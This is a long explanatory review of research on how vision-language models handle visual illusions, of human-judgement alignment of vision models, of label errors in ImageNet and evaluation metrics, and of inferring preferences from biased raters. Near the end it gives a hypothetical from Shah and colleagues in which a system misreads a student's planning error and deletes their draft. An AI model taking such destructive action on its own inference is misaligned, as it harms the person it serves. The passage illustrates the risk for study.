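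Some of that drop has nothing to do with illusions, since small differences are hard to see. To allow for this, the researchers made the same alterations to versions of the images without the misleading surroundings, and calculated a ratio:

R = (drop in accuracy with the surroundings) / (drop in accuracy without them)

Without the surroundings, altering the pictures lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%. Its R is therefore 87.3/44.3, or 1.97, so altering a picture lowered its accuracy about twice as much when the picture resembled a famous illusion. R was 1.01 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.54 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Even without the surroundings, altering the pictures lowered Qwen's accuracy from 88.3% to 19.1%. Sun and colleagues conclude that no single cause explains every model. They think GPT-5's memory overrides the visual input, while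 the Qwen models have trouble with the visual comparison itself.

They also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84. Looking more carefully should not have made the model worse on the originals. Perhaps GPT-5 switched its default answer from "same" to "different", or stopped relying on memory and then fell for the illusion. The test can't distinguish these possibilities because the model never had to say which shape was larger.

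### A line that lands on the wrong dot

To rule out recall, researchers need an illusion that models haven't read about. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues used an obscure one that Watanabe had drawn. A short line inside a circle at the lower left of the picture slopes upwards at 23.5 degrees. Eleven dots run down the right edge. The line would hit the top dot if extended with a ruler, but most people expect it to land much lower.

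The researchers showed the picture to 131 people online and to five VLMs. They asked separately which dot the line would hit, counting from the top and counting from the bottom. They then combined the two answers into an index:

illusion index = [(answer from top − 1) + (11 − answer from bottom)] / 2

A correct pair of answers scores 0, and choosing the bottom dot both times scores 10.

| Observer | Average answer from top (correct: 1) | Average answer from bottom (correct: 11) | Illusion index |
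|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

Only six people chose the top dot when counting from the top. The models did so in 2 of 299 attempts.

Simple recall is unlikely to explain these answers. In a separate test, four VLMs did not name the illusion in any of 80 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 named three classic illusions every time. The test is less informative about Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which named the classic illusions in only 4 of 60 attempts.

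The researchers then looked inside Qwen2.5-VL-32B, whose weights are public. They made 68 similar drawings with known angles and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the angle from the vision encoder's numbers. On drawings left out of the fitting, its estimates were off by about 2.2 degrees on average. A similar probe for locating the correct dot was off by 0.6 dots on average, while the model's own answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. The encoder therefore seems to pass on enough information for the model to answer correctly.

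This is fairly good evidence that Qwen's encoder doesn't distort what it sees, though a probe shows only that the information is present. The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, and the language model may never have learned to use the same information.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B processes its input in 64 successive layers. To see where the answer went wrong, the researchers used the logit lens, which estimates the word or digit the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. They started the model's reply with "The line would hit the" and tracked the probability of each digit. The correct digit, 1, became the most likely around layers 35 to 45, at 40–50%, but 5 then overtook it. By the last layer, 1 had dropped to 4% and 5 was at 29%.

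When the reply began with "The topmost dot is the", the digit 1 remained the most likely answer and ended at a probability of 94%. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the model computes the correct dot and then replaces it in the late layers when the task is a visual judgement.

That reading may be right, but the experiment used only one picture, and its correct answer was always 1. If those middle layers tend to favour the digit 1 for some other reason, such as that counts often start with 1, the results would look the same. The comparison with "The topmost dot is the" doesn't rule this out, because 1 is the right answer there too.

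### Warnings to the model

Watanabe and colleagues also tried to correct Qwen2.5-VL-32B by changing the prompt. Without a warning, the model answered 5.45 on average when counting from the top. Calling the picture a visual illusion lowered the average to 5.35, as did naming the Watanabe illusion. Telling the model to ignore prior knowledge and use only the line's pixel-level geometry lowered it to 5.20, and having the model describe the slope before answering lowered it to 5.10. A hint that the line usually lands near the top had more effect, lowering the average to 4.20.

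They also added 390 short passages that gave the model an identity, a setting or a mood. Some cast it as an architect who instinctively reads angles, or a hunter with excellent eyesight. No group of passages moved the model's average answer closer to the correct dot.

Every prompt began by asking the model to answer "based on your visual impression alone" and not to measure anything. A prompt that also asks for pixel-level geometry gives mixed instructions, and a model that reported how the line looks would be following part of them. The warnings didn't change Qwen's reported impression much, but they might still work if the prompt asked only for the true answer.

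Telling Qwen the answer did work. When told that the correct dot was the first from the top, it gave an average "visual estimate" of 1.35. People still see an illusion after they learn the truth, so Qwen probably just repeated the number it was given.

### Human labels or a preference for the middle

Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the models learned the error from human-derived data. Older research found that people see nearly horizontal lines as more horizontal than they are. If descriptions and labels written by people reflect this tendency, a VLM could learn it and apply it to a figure it had never seen.

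This would be a clear case of a model learning a shared error from people's reports, but the researchers inferred this without testing it. They didn't examine any training data or compare models trained on different labels. Ordinary captions seldom mention a line's angle or where it would land, so it isn't obvious how this bias would get into them. Even if it did, the labels could have come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, without raters' choices contributing.

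A simpler explanation is that models favour middle numbers when unsure. The correct dot was at the end of the row, so a bias towards the middle would look like the human error. An observer who always chose the sixth dot would have an illusion index of 5, and one who guessed at random would average 5. Both Qwen models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored within 0.2 of 5.

If an observer means the same dot when counting from either end, the two answers must add up to 12. People's averages add up to 11.0, but Claude's add up to only 8.3, because it answered about 4 whichever end it counted from. Those answers refer to two different dots, one above the middle and one below it, so Claude seems to have favored a particular number more than a particular place in the picture.

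But a preference for the middle can't explain all the results. GPT-5.5's answers put the line well below the middle, near where it would land if it were almost flat. Gemini's two averages add up to 12.1 and point to roughly the seventh dot. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to mark the dot the line would hit with a star instead of giving a number, and it drew the star near the sixth dot. But that was a single image, and a preference for middle positions would also explain it.

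*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) reports another case of a model drifting towards typical values. When Llama-4 Maverick estimates magnitudes, its answers move towards the average, as people's do. One explanation is that an observer with a noisy measurement gives some weight to what is typical. This often reduces error, and a model could learn to do it from any task with uncertain answers, without copying a human bias.

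Errors can also arise in the language model when no illusion is involved. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) tested how well VLMs judge the number of objects in a picture. Information about the number appeared early in the vision encoder, and better and worse models differed mainly in the language model. So Qwen's trouble with the line could be an ordinary failure to turn visual information into a number. This would also fit Sun and colleagues' finding that the Qwen models struggled to compare shapes even without an illusion. Their tests measured only the models' answers, so the limits they describe as visual could lie in the language model.

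New pictures could distinguish these explanations. If the correct dot were the sixth, a preference for the middle would cause little error, but seeing the line as flatter would still push answers down. If the correct dot were near the bottom, a preference for the middle would push answers up. Watanabe and colleagues recommend testing pictures with the correct dot in the middle. Until somebody does, the result is good evidence that VLMs misjudge this figure but only weak evidence that they learned the mistake from people.

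### What the lines are and how they look

A second study by the same lead researcher, *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026), tested whether models can distinguish facts from appearances. Watanabe drew 300 new images of 25 classic illusions, including normal versions, versions with the misleading elements reversed, and controls without those elements. In the reversed Müller-Lyer figure, for example, the fins make the other line look longer.

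He asked about each image in eight ways, which he calls an instruction ladder. For two lines, the neutral question was "Which line looks longer?" One version warned the model not to be fooled. Three others told it that the picture was an illusion, what kind of illusion it was, or what the illusion was called. Another stated that the lines were equal and asked which still looked longer. Another gave a false fact before asking about appearance. Only one version asked which line was actually longer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with and without extra thinking before the answer, gave 460,800 answers in total.

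| Model | Illusory answers to the question about physical fact | Illusory answers about appearance, after being told the truth | Share of side answers that followed the illusion, after being told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 55% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 85% |

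The last column corrects for a problem with the wording. A prompt that says the lines are equal and then asks which looks longer "even so" encourages the model to pick a side. A model that always said "top" would then give many illusory answers by luck. Watanabe therefore counted only answers that named a side, and pooled the results for the normal and reversed images. A fixed preference for one side would score 50% on this measure. Haiku without thinking scored 55%, so its many illusory answers are little evidence of an illusion. Sonnet's answers mostly switched sides when the fins or surroundings were reversed.

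Sonnet did well on the Müller-Lyer figure, given that questions about fact and appearance have different correct answers. It reported the illusion when asked about appearance and seldom did so when asked about fact. Telling the model that the picture was an illusion, or naming the illusion, did not reduce illusory answers about appearance. The warning not to be fooled did reduce them, especially with thinking on.

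The results on physical fact may be less impressive than they look. The lines were equal in every normal and reversed image of two lines, so a model could answer correctly by recognising the figure and recalling that its lines are the same. Watanabe also included images with a real difference of 10%, and in three of the four settings, the model chose the larger side at least 99% of the time. But these were all control images, which had no misleading elements. The fake illusions that GPT-4o and GPT-5 got wrong combined a real difference with misleading elements, so this experiment doesn't show whether Sonnet 5.5 would pass that test.

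Recall clearly affected some of the answers. In the Kanizsa figure, shapes like discs with a slice missing are arranged so that people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the shapes to face outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported one 90–100% of the time. They also said that patterns seemed to move or shimmer after he had removed the features that make people see movement. In a preliminary check, the illusion's name and typical answer appeared in summaries of the models' thinking before the models replied.

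Other results are harder to explain as recall of a fixed answer. In the rotating snakes illusion, the order of light and dark patches determines which way the rings seem to turn. When Watanabe reversed that order, Sonnet with thinking changed its answer to match, choosing the predicted direction 99% of the time. He also falsely told the models that the side the illusion makes look smaller was the larger one. Sonnet usually accepted such statements on control images, but on illusions its answers about which side was larger still mostly followed the misleading elements.

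This rules out that Sonnet always gives one memorised answer per figure, but it doesn't show that Sonnet sees what people see. A model that had read that the line with spreading fins looks longer could apply the rule to a new drawing, whichever line had those fins. Watanabe says he cannot separate such learned descriptions from something like human perception with his data. He also tested models from only one developer and collected no human answers, relying on the literature for what people see in each figure.

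### Unbalanced training images

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, think models learn to treat anything that resembles an illusion as an illusion, mainly because almost every illusion image on the internet is a genuine one. A model trained on these images has seen many Ebbinghaus figures with equal circles and hardly any that look similar but have unequal circles. They reject the idea that models inherit human perception.

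Wang and Wang worked with Google's Gemini Flash models in a public competition that used altered illusions from Sun and colleagues' collection. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and did much worse than chance on altered ones. They argue that inherited perception wouldn't produce such a one-sided pattern, because people can be fooled in either direction. They add that human illusions depend on particular mechanisms in early vision, which a model that processes an image as a grid of patches doesn't obviously have.

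The researchers then let the model draw lines on the picture, crop parts of it and place the crops side by side. To check whether a line was straight, the model drew a straight reference line next to it, nearly always in a suitable place. Yet it often classified the original line as straight even when the annotated picture clearly showed it curving away. In another task, the model could read colour values directly. When two values differed by the smallest possible step, it detected the difference but labelled the colours "effectively the same".

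These observations make it less likely that weak vision is the whole problem, since the model could place a line accurately and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. They also show that giving a model a way to check its impression doesn't guarantee that it will use the result. But Wang and Wang give no overall accuracy figures, so it is unclear how much the tools help. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 90.48% accuracy in the same competition when they edited the images to weaken the misleading surroundings and also used prompting and repeated votes.

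Unbalanced training images convincingly explain why models call unequal lines equal, but not why they make errors on the obscure figure with the dots, where they had no famous answer to repeat. Wang and Wang also didn't examine any training data or retrain a model on a balanced set. Their argument about early vision counts against the idea that models have distorted vision, but not against the idea that they learned what people report seeing, because a model can learn that people call one grey patch darker without having anything like a human eye.

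### Colour illusions and the choice of labels

Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) ran the most direct test of labels in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, generating 19,000 realistic images, half with a colour illusion and half without. In a contrast illusion, two patches have identical colours, but the one on a brighter background looks darker. In a stripe illusion, dark stripes change how the colours between them look. In a filter illusion, a coloured filter removes every red pixel from a photograph, but a player's uniform still looks red.

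Most illusion images on the internet are famous, so the researchers generated new ones that models were less likely to recall. They hired 241 people to check the images, and kept an image as an illusion only if it fooled most of the five people who saw it. They first trained open VLMs on images without illusions, so that poor colour comparison wouldn't distort the results. The models then got more than 75% of those images right but did much worse on the illusions. Some of their errors matched what people see, and others matched neither what people see nor the actual pixel values.

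Mao and colleagues next trained copies of one model, LLaVA-1.5 7B, on different labels for illusion images. A copy trained on pixel values gave the physically correct answer to more than 90% of new contrast and stripe illusions. Training on what people reported seeing had a weaker effect. The researchers then trained another copy on both kinds of label, specifying in each question whether it was about pixel values or human perception.

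| Illusion | Correct about pixel values, before | Correct about pixel values, after | Matches people on perception, before | Matches people on perception, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 35.4% | 83.9% | 37.4% | 79.0% |
| Stripe | 30.3% | 84.5% | 40.1% | 76.7% |
| Filter | 20.0% | 68.0% | 64.6% | 82.3% |

Before training, the model gave similar answers whether it was asked what people see in an image or what is physically there. After training, it could usually tell the two questions apart. The wording of the question and the source of the label therefore matter a lot. If developers ask what is physically there but label the image with what people see, they risk training the model to make the human error. Labelling each question with its own correct answer largely avoids that conflict, at least for this one small model and these kinds of image.

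The same research shows that networks can make errors on colour illusions without learning from human reports of them. Mao and colleagues trained several networks that had no language model to say which of two rectangles was darker, or whether they matched. They used 6,000 simple images without illusions, for which human perception and pixel values agree. The networks scored over 95% on new images without illusions, but their accuracy fell on illusions. They can't have learned these errors from the training labels, which contained no illusory answers. But the drop in accuracy could also mean that the illusion images were unfamiliar, and the main results don't show how often the networks erred in the same direction as people.

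Language may still contribute. When the researchers asked a multilingual VLM about contrast illusions in English, Chinese and Russian, it tended to be more accurate about colours that its training text described in more detail, for example as "dark red" or "bright red" instead of just "red". This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the words available for a colour influence how well a model judges it.

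Filter illusions also show that it can be hard to decide what counts as an error. The pixels in the edited photograph aren't red, but the uniform was red before the researchers applied the filter. Somebody who asks what colour the player is wearing probably wants to know about the uniform, so a rater can sensibly mark "red" as correct even though it would be wrong as a description of the pixels.

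### The missing test of preference training

None of these experiments measures how raters' choices affect a VLM's answers about illusions. Mao and colleagues changed the labels in supervised fine-tuning, and the other studies tested finished models. No published study seems to compare one VLM's answers to illusions immediately before and after preference training.

Researchers have made such comparisons for other visual errors. *LPOI* (2025), for example, tests VLMs before and after preference tuning on standard measures of hallucination, which includes describing objects that aren't in the picture. The same approach would work for illusions if the test included unfamiliar figures, some figures with real differences, and separate questions about fact and appearance. More illusory answers to the factual questions after tuning would suggest that preference tuning had made the problem worse.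 To attribute the increase to the raters, researchers would also need to check whether the raters had preferred illusory answers in the training data.

The result is hard to predict because raters could push a model either way. A rater who doesn't recognise the Müller-Lyer figure may well prefer the answer that one line is longer. Another who remembers it from school would prefer the answer that the lines are equal, and might do so even for an altered figure whose lines differ in length if they didn't look closely. Obscure illusions are therefore a better test of shared perceptual error than famous ones.

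Preference training could also affect what a model leaves out. Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, collected 650 photographs of illusions from everyday life, such as a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. When they asked models to describe the pictures, roughly 30–60% of the descriptions, depending on the model, favoured neither the illusion nor the truth. Most of these ignored the confusing part and made safe statements about less important things.

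Zhao and colleagues suspect that training rewards such descriptions because they contain no mistakes. They didn't test this, and a model might also leave out the painted car because it failed to detect it. But the idea fits how raters compare answers. A rater who mistakes the painted convertible for a real one might reject a description that says it is paint, and would have little reason to object to one that mentions only the van and the street.

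## Training vision models to match human perceptual judgments

Some illusions come from assumptions that usually give the right answer, so removing every human-like tendency from a vision model could make it worse. In a well-known picture by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, a cylinder casts a shadow across a checkerboard. Two of the squares are exactly the same shade of grey on the page, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the lighting and the paint:

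light reaching the eye = light falling on the surface × share the surface reflects

Suppose a dark square on a checkerboard is in full light and reflects 20% of it, while a pale square in shadow receives a third as much light but reflects 60%. The same amount of light reaches the eye from both. People allow for the shadow and judge the second square to be paler. They would be right about the paint on a real checkerboard, although they are wrong about a printed image of it, where both squares are the same grey. A model that only compared pixel values would wrongly label the paint on the two real squares as the same shade.

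Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Geometric Visual Illusions as Perceptual Inductive Biases for Vision Models* that no system can generalise from limited examples without prior assumptions. Human perception is one possible source of these assumptions. But the benefit isn't equally clear for every illusion, and psychologists still disagree about what causes the Müller-Lyer effect.

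### The odd-one-out task

A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to images it treats as similar. Cognitive scientists test which images people treat as similar by showing them three and asking which one doesn't belong. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on background colour and texture.

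A model's answer follows from its representations. Let S_ij be the similarity of images i and j, which one gets by multiplying their two lists number by number and adding up the results. Then:

P(k is the odd one out) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

The model is most likely to pick an image as the odd one out when the other two are the most similar pair. If the similarity is 2 for the fox and cat, 1 for the fox and starfish, and 0 for the cat and starfish, the model picks the starfish 67% of the time. If people pick it 90% of the time, training increases the similarity between the fox and cat and reduces the starfish's similarity to both.

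In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues used this task to reshape several vision models. Google DeepMind led the work, which *Nature* published in November 2025. The human answers came from THINGS, a dataset with millions of judgements about 1,854 kinds of object. THINGS has too few images to train a large model directly. According to Lampinen and Greff, models quickly overfit to them and forget many of their earlier skills.

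The researchers therefore started with a powerful existing model, left it unchanged, and trained a small layer on top to predict people's answers, including how much they would disagree. They used this "teacher" to answer millions of odd-one-out questions about a million photographs. They then trained other models to match the teacher's answers, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

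The teacher works much like a reward model in RLHF. It extends a limited set of human judgements to many new cases, and would also extend any error that people share. It agreed with people on 61.7% of test questions. Guessing would give 33%, and disagreement between people limits any model to about 67%.

Similarity judgments are fairly safe to learn from people because questions about similarity often have no correct answer. Someone who groups a dolphin with a shark rather than a cow has given a reasonable answer about appearance, and would be mistaken only if the question were about ancestry.

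### Gains from matching people

Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 participants, and the retrained models agreed with these much more often than the original models did. The gains were largest on questions about broadly different categories, where the original models matched the majority's choice 36–57% of the time and the retrained ones 66–69%. An individual participant agreed with the majority of the others only 62% of the time, so the retrained models predicted the usual answer better than a typical person did. The retrained models also tended to be less certain on questions that took people longer to answer.

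Retraining also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 comparisons in which the researchers gave each model a single labelled example of every category. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One of the original models had placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour or texture. Retraining moved them closer to other animals, which makes a single picture of a lizard more useful as an example of an animal.

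These tests are good evidence that people's sense of how objects relate can help a model. They don't show that copying people's mistakes helps, because they mostly involve objects that people can recognise. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that human judgement is "full of flaws", and leave open how a model could learn from people without adopting those flaws. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) later confirmed the increase in agreement with people. Nine of the retrained models predicted people's odd-one-out choices 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 48.0% for the originals.

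### Tasks that improved and tasks that got worse

The kind of similarity people judge makes a big difference. *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people see a reference image and choose which of two variations is more like it. The images in each set show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. The dataset includes only sets on which all six to ten raters agreed.

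Tuning on these choices reduced counting errors in 35 of 36 comparisons. It also improved 16 of 20 results on dividing an image into its parts and 27 of 36 on estimating depth. The models also got better at finding a shop's picture of a garment from a customer's photograph. The counting result surprised the researchers, who had trained the models only on similarity. They suspect that people notice how many objects each picture contains when comparing pictures, so the choices carry information about number.

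The models often got worse at classifying natural images. DINOv2's accuracy at identifying cat and dog breeds, for example, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on NIGHTS makes it harder for a model to separate categories that look alike. Two dogs of different breeds in the same pose may look very similar to a person who isn't asked about breeds, and a model that learns to treat them as similar gets worse at telling the breeds apart.

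Muttenthaler and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and pet dataset, where accuracy rose 2.7-fold after retraining. Their test gave the model only one example of each breed, so the results aren't directly comparable. The training also differed, since the THINGS judgements are about kinds of object and the NIGHTS judgements are about how a scene looks. Neither dataset is better for every task. When Sundaram and colleagues tuned models directly on THINGS, counting and garment search got worse.

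Later work suggests that the losses can sometimes be avoided. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beginning With You*, used the NIGHTS judgements at the start of training instead of the end, then trained the model on ordinary images and text. They report better performance across 29 classification tests. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) reports that tuning video models on people's judgements of social similarity did not reduce their ability to recognise actions.

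A model can also become more human-like without training on human similarity judgements, so agreement with people is weak evidence that a model learned from them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort images into a few very broad groups matched human similarity judgements better than any other network in the comparison. The researchers derived these groups from other models or from raw pixels.

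Human-like representations may be easier for people to understand. Colin, Oliver and Serre asked 228 participants to predict where in a new image a model's internal feature would respond (*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*). Participants did better with models that agreed with people about broad categories (a correlation of 0.84), but agreement about fine visual detail made no clear difference. The study included only six models, so the first result could easily change.

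### Adding illusions to training

Yang and colleagues used human perception more directly. They generated drawings of five kinds of geometric illusion, including the Müller-Lyer figure, and matching drawings without the misleading elements. They added these to the training data for two image classifiers, which had to recognise 100 kinds of object and detect whether a drawing contained an illusion.

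The best of three set-ups raised the average accuracy of a vision transformer, a type of network with few built-in assumptions about images, from 87.24% to 87.59% on ordinary photographs. This gain is very small but probably real, since it is an average over ten runs. For ResNet-50, an older type of network with more such assumptions, the best set-up raised accuracy from 85.11% to 85.14%, which is well within the variation between training runs.

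The experiment also didn't teach the models to make human errors. The labels recorded whether the misleading elements were present, and never marked one line as longer. Any task that made a network attend to lines and angles might have worked as well. Yang and colleagues also varied the strength of the illusions and found no consistent effect on accuracy with photographs. If the illusions themselves had caused the gain, one would expect their strength to matter.

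### Labels that record the expected object

Training a vision model to match human judgments goes wrong when the labels don't match what is in the picture. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used for over a decade to train and test vision models.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators chose its labels. They searched the web for the name of a category, showed the resulting pictures to crowdworkers, and asked which ones contained an object from that category. The crowdworkers never chose between categories and didn't know what the others were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who sees a terrier and has only one breed name to consider will probably approve it, even if it's the wrong one. Crowdworkers would share this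 error, so asking more of them wouldn't remove it.

Tsipras and colleagues then asked new annotators to choose the main object in each picture. Of 2,156 pictures with several objects, 650 had an ImageNet label that most annotators didn't choose. A picture labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, might mainly show a military uniform. Models still predicted the ImageNet label for these pictures much more often than chance, so they had apparently learned the dataset's labelling patterns. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) pointed out that scoring models against a single label can penalise a correct description.

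More recently, in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images, which are used to test models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images needed more than one label. One photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical to the viper to non-experts. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

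With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5–6% for language models that read images. Part of the rise comes from more generous scoring, which accepts any of several objects as the answer. The language models may have gained more because the old labels counted some of their correct answers as errors, while the classifiers had learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Volkov and colleagues also cite an earlier study of difficult images, in which trained annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it disagreed with them. They did not accept it in the rest, which is a reason not to replace them with the model.

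Tests made from images that models get wrong can have even more label errors. If 12% of labels are wrong, and models' answers differ from 90% of the wrong labels but only 10% of the right ones, then wrong labels account for 55% of the mismatches. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a test of this kind, have a wrong label. A model could score 100% on it only by repeating all of those errors.

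People also label objects that they expect to see but that aren't there. POPE, a popular test of whether models describe objects that aren't in a picture, takes its answers from an older set of human labels. According to *RePOPE* (2025), 9.3% of the questions marked "yes" should have been marked "no", usually because the picture contained a similar or related object. A model that correctly said the object was absent would lose marks on these questions.

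### Metrics that prefer typical pictures

Developers of image generators often use automatic metrics to score how well a picture matches a prompt. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether these metrics prefer a typical picture to a correct one. One prompt describes an animal beside a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The researchers made 45,400 such pairs about animals, objects and people. For pairs about people, "typical" meant fitting a social stereotype.

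Six annotators judged 900 of the pairs, and their majority choice was the human reference. The table shows how often people and several metrics picked the correct picture.

| Evaluator | Animals | Objects | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 82% | 86% |
| CLIPScore | 25% | 32% | 28% |
| PickScore | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 62% | 48% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 56% | 54% | 51% |

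People usually chose correctly in this test, so the fault was in the metrics. The preference for familiar text described earlier, by contrast, appeared in human ratings. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from human preferences, but CLIPScore, which compares representations of the picture and the prompt, did not and performed at least as badly, so preference training can't be the only cause. The test also counts a tie as a failure, which may make some metrics look more biased than they are.

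Roy and colleagues trained a new metric on similar pairs of pictures, and it chose the correct picture 91–98% of the time. But the correct picture is always the less typical one, so the metric could have learned to prefer unusual pictures. They present it only as a first attempt.

### Choosing what to train on

Before collecting labels, a developer can ask whether the model should report what a person would see or what is actually there. Human judgement is the right standard for a tool that finds similar-looking clothes, even where that judgement involves an illusion. A model that measures cracks in a bridge should get its labels from instrument readings, even if every rater disagrees with them.

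"What is there" can still be ambiguous, since on Adelson's checkerboard it could mean the grey on the page or the paint on the depicted board. If users will ask about both, developers should make clear which one each training question is about, as in the colour-illusion experiment in which one model was trained on both pixel values and human reports.

Raters also need a clear question. Roy and colleagues asked their annotators which picture better matched the prompt. If they had asked which picture was more likable, many annotators would probably have chosen the cat over the cockroach, and a metric trained on those choices would have learned little about counting branches.

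## Correcting the training signal for known rater biases

Standard feedback training treats every vote as equally reliable. A choice on the Linda problem, which most people get wrong, counts as much as a choice between two recipes. A developer who knows where people tend to err could still use human feedback but give doubtful votes less weight, subtract a penalty from the reward, or let the model keep its own answer when a label looks wrong. All three methods require a way to tell raters' mistakes from their preferences, which the votes alone don't provide.

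### One vote, several explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide the causes of a person's behaviour into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns those wants into actions, including any biases. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner lead to the same actions.

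Suppose a rater votes for the answer that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Each row of this table predicts that vote:

| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
|---|---|
| The more probable statement | Mistakes resemblance for probability |
| The statement that best fits Linda's description | Makes no mistakes |
| The statement that fits her description worst | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
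| Nothing in particular | Picks this kind of answer out of habit |

A developer should train the model to say "bank teller" if they believe the first row, and to give the rater's answer if they believe the second.

Collecting more of a rater's answers doesn't separate their biases from their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, and prove that every reward function is still compatible with that behaviour. Their proof is that for any reward function, one can imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour.

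When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. The paper's main result is that this doesn't help, because the absurd explanations are simple. A program for "this person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly" needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. A realistic explanation needs much more detail, such as why an irrelevant number has more effect on what people will pay for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person who wants something from one who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. Part of this argument is informal. How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture.

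The observer therefore has to add an assumption about what people want or how they err. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, and note that people constantly make such assumptions about each other and often agree. Information about how someone reached a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice bets on a strong poker hand against Bob. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think he has the better hand. An observer who could read her reasoning correctly would know which. Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker substitute, since most participants in Wu's choice-blindness experiment justified choices they hadn't made.

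For factual questions, a developer can reasonably assume that raters want the truth. Choices between gambles offer no such starting point.

### Learning how people err

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But a system that explains the behaviour as a strong preference for short-term rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

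Because assuming the wrong bias can be this harmful, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the bias from data. They simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some of these people were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a nearby prize. A neural network learned how each simulated person planned, and the researchers used it to infer what that person wanted. To get around the identifiability problem, they assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that they knew the person's goals on some tasks or that the person's planning was close to optimal.

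With these assumptions, acting on the inferred goals earned 86–90% of the maximum reward on average. The same network earned 80% under the assumption that people choose well apart from random noise, and 67% under the assumption that they choose perfectly. Without the starting assumption that people are nearly optimal, and with no known goals to learn from, the result fell to about 3%, as expected from the identifiability argument.

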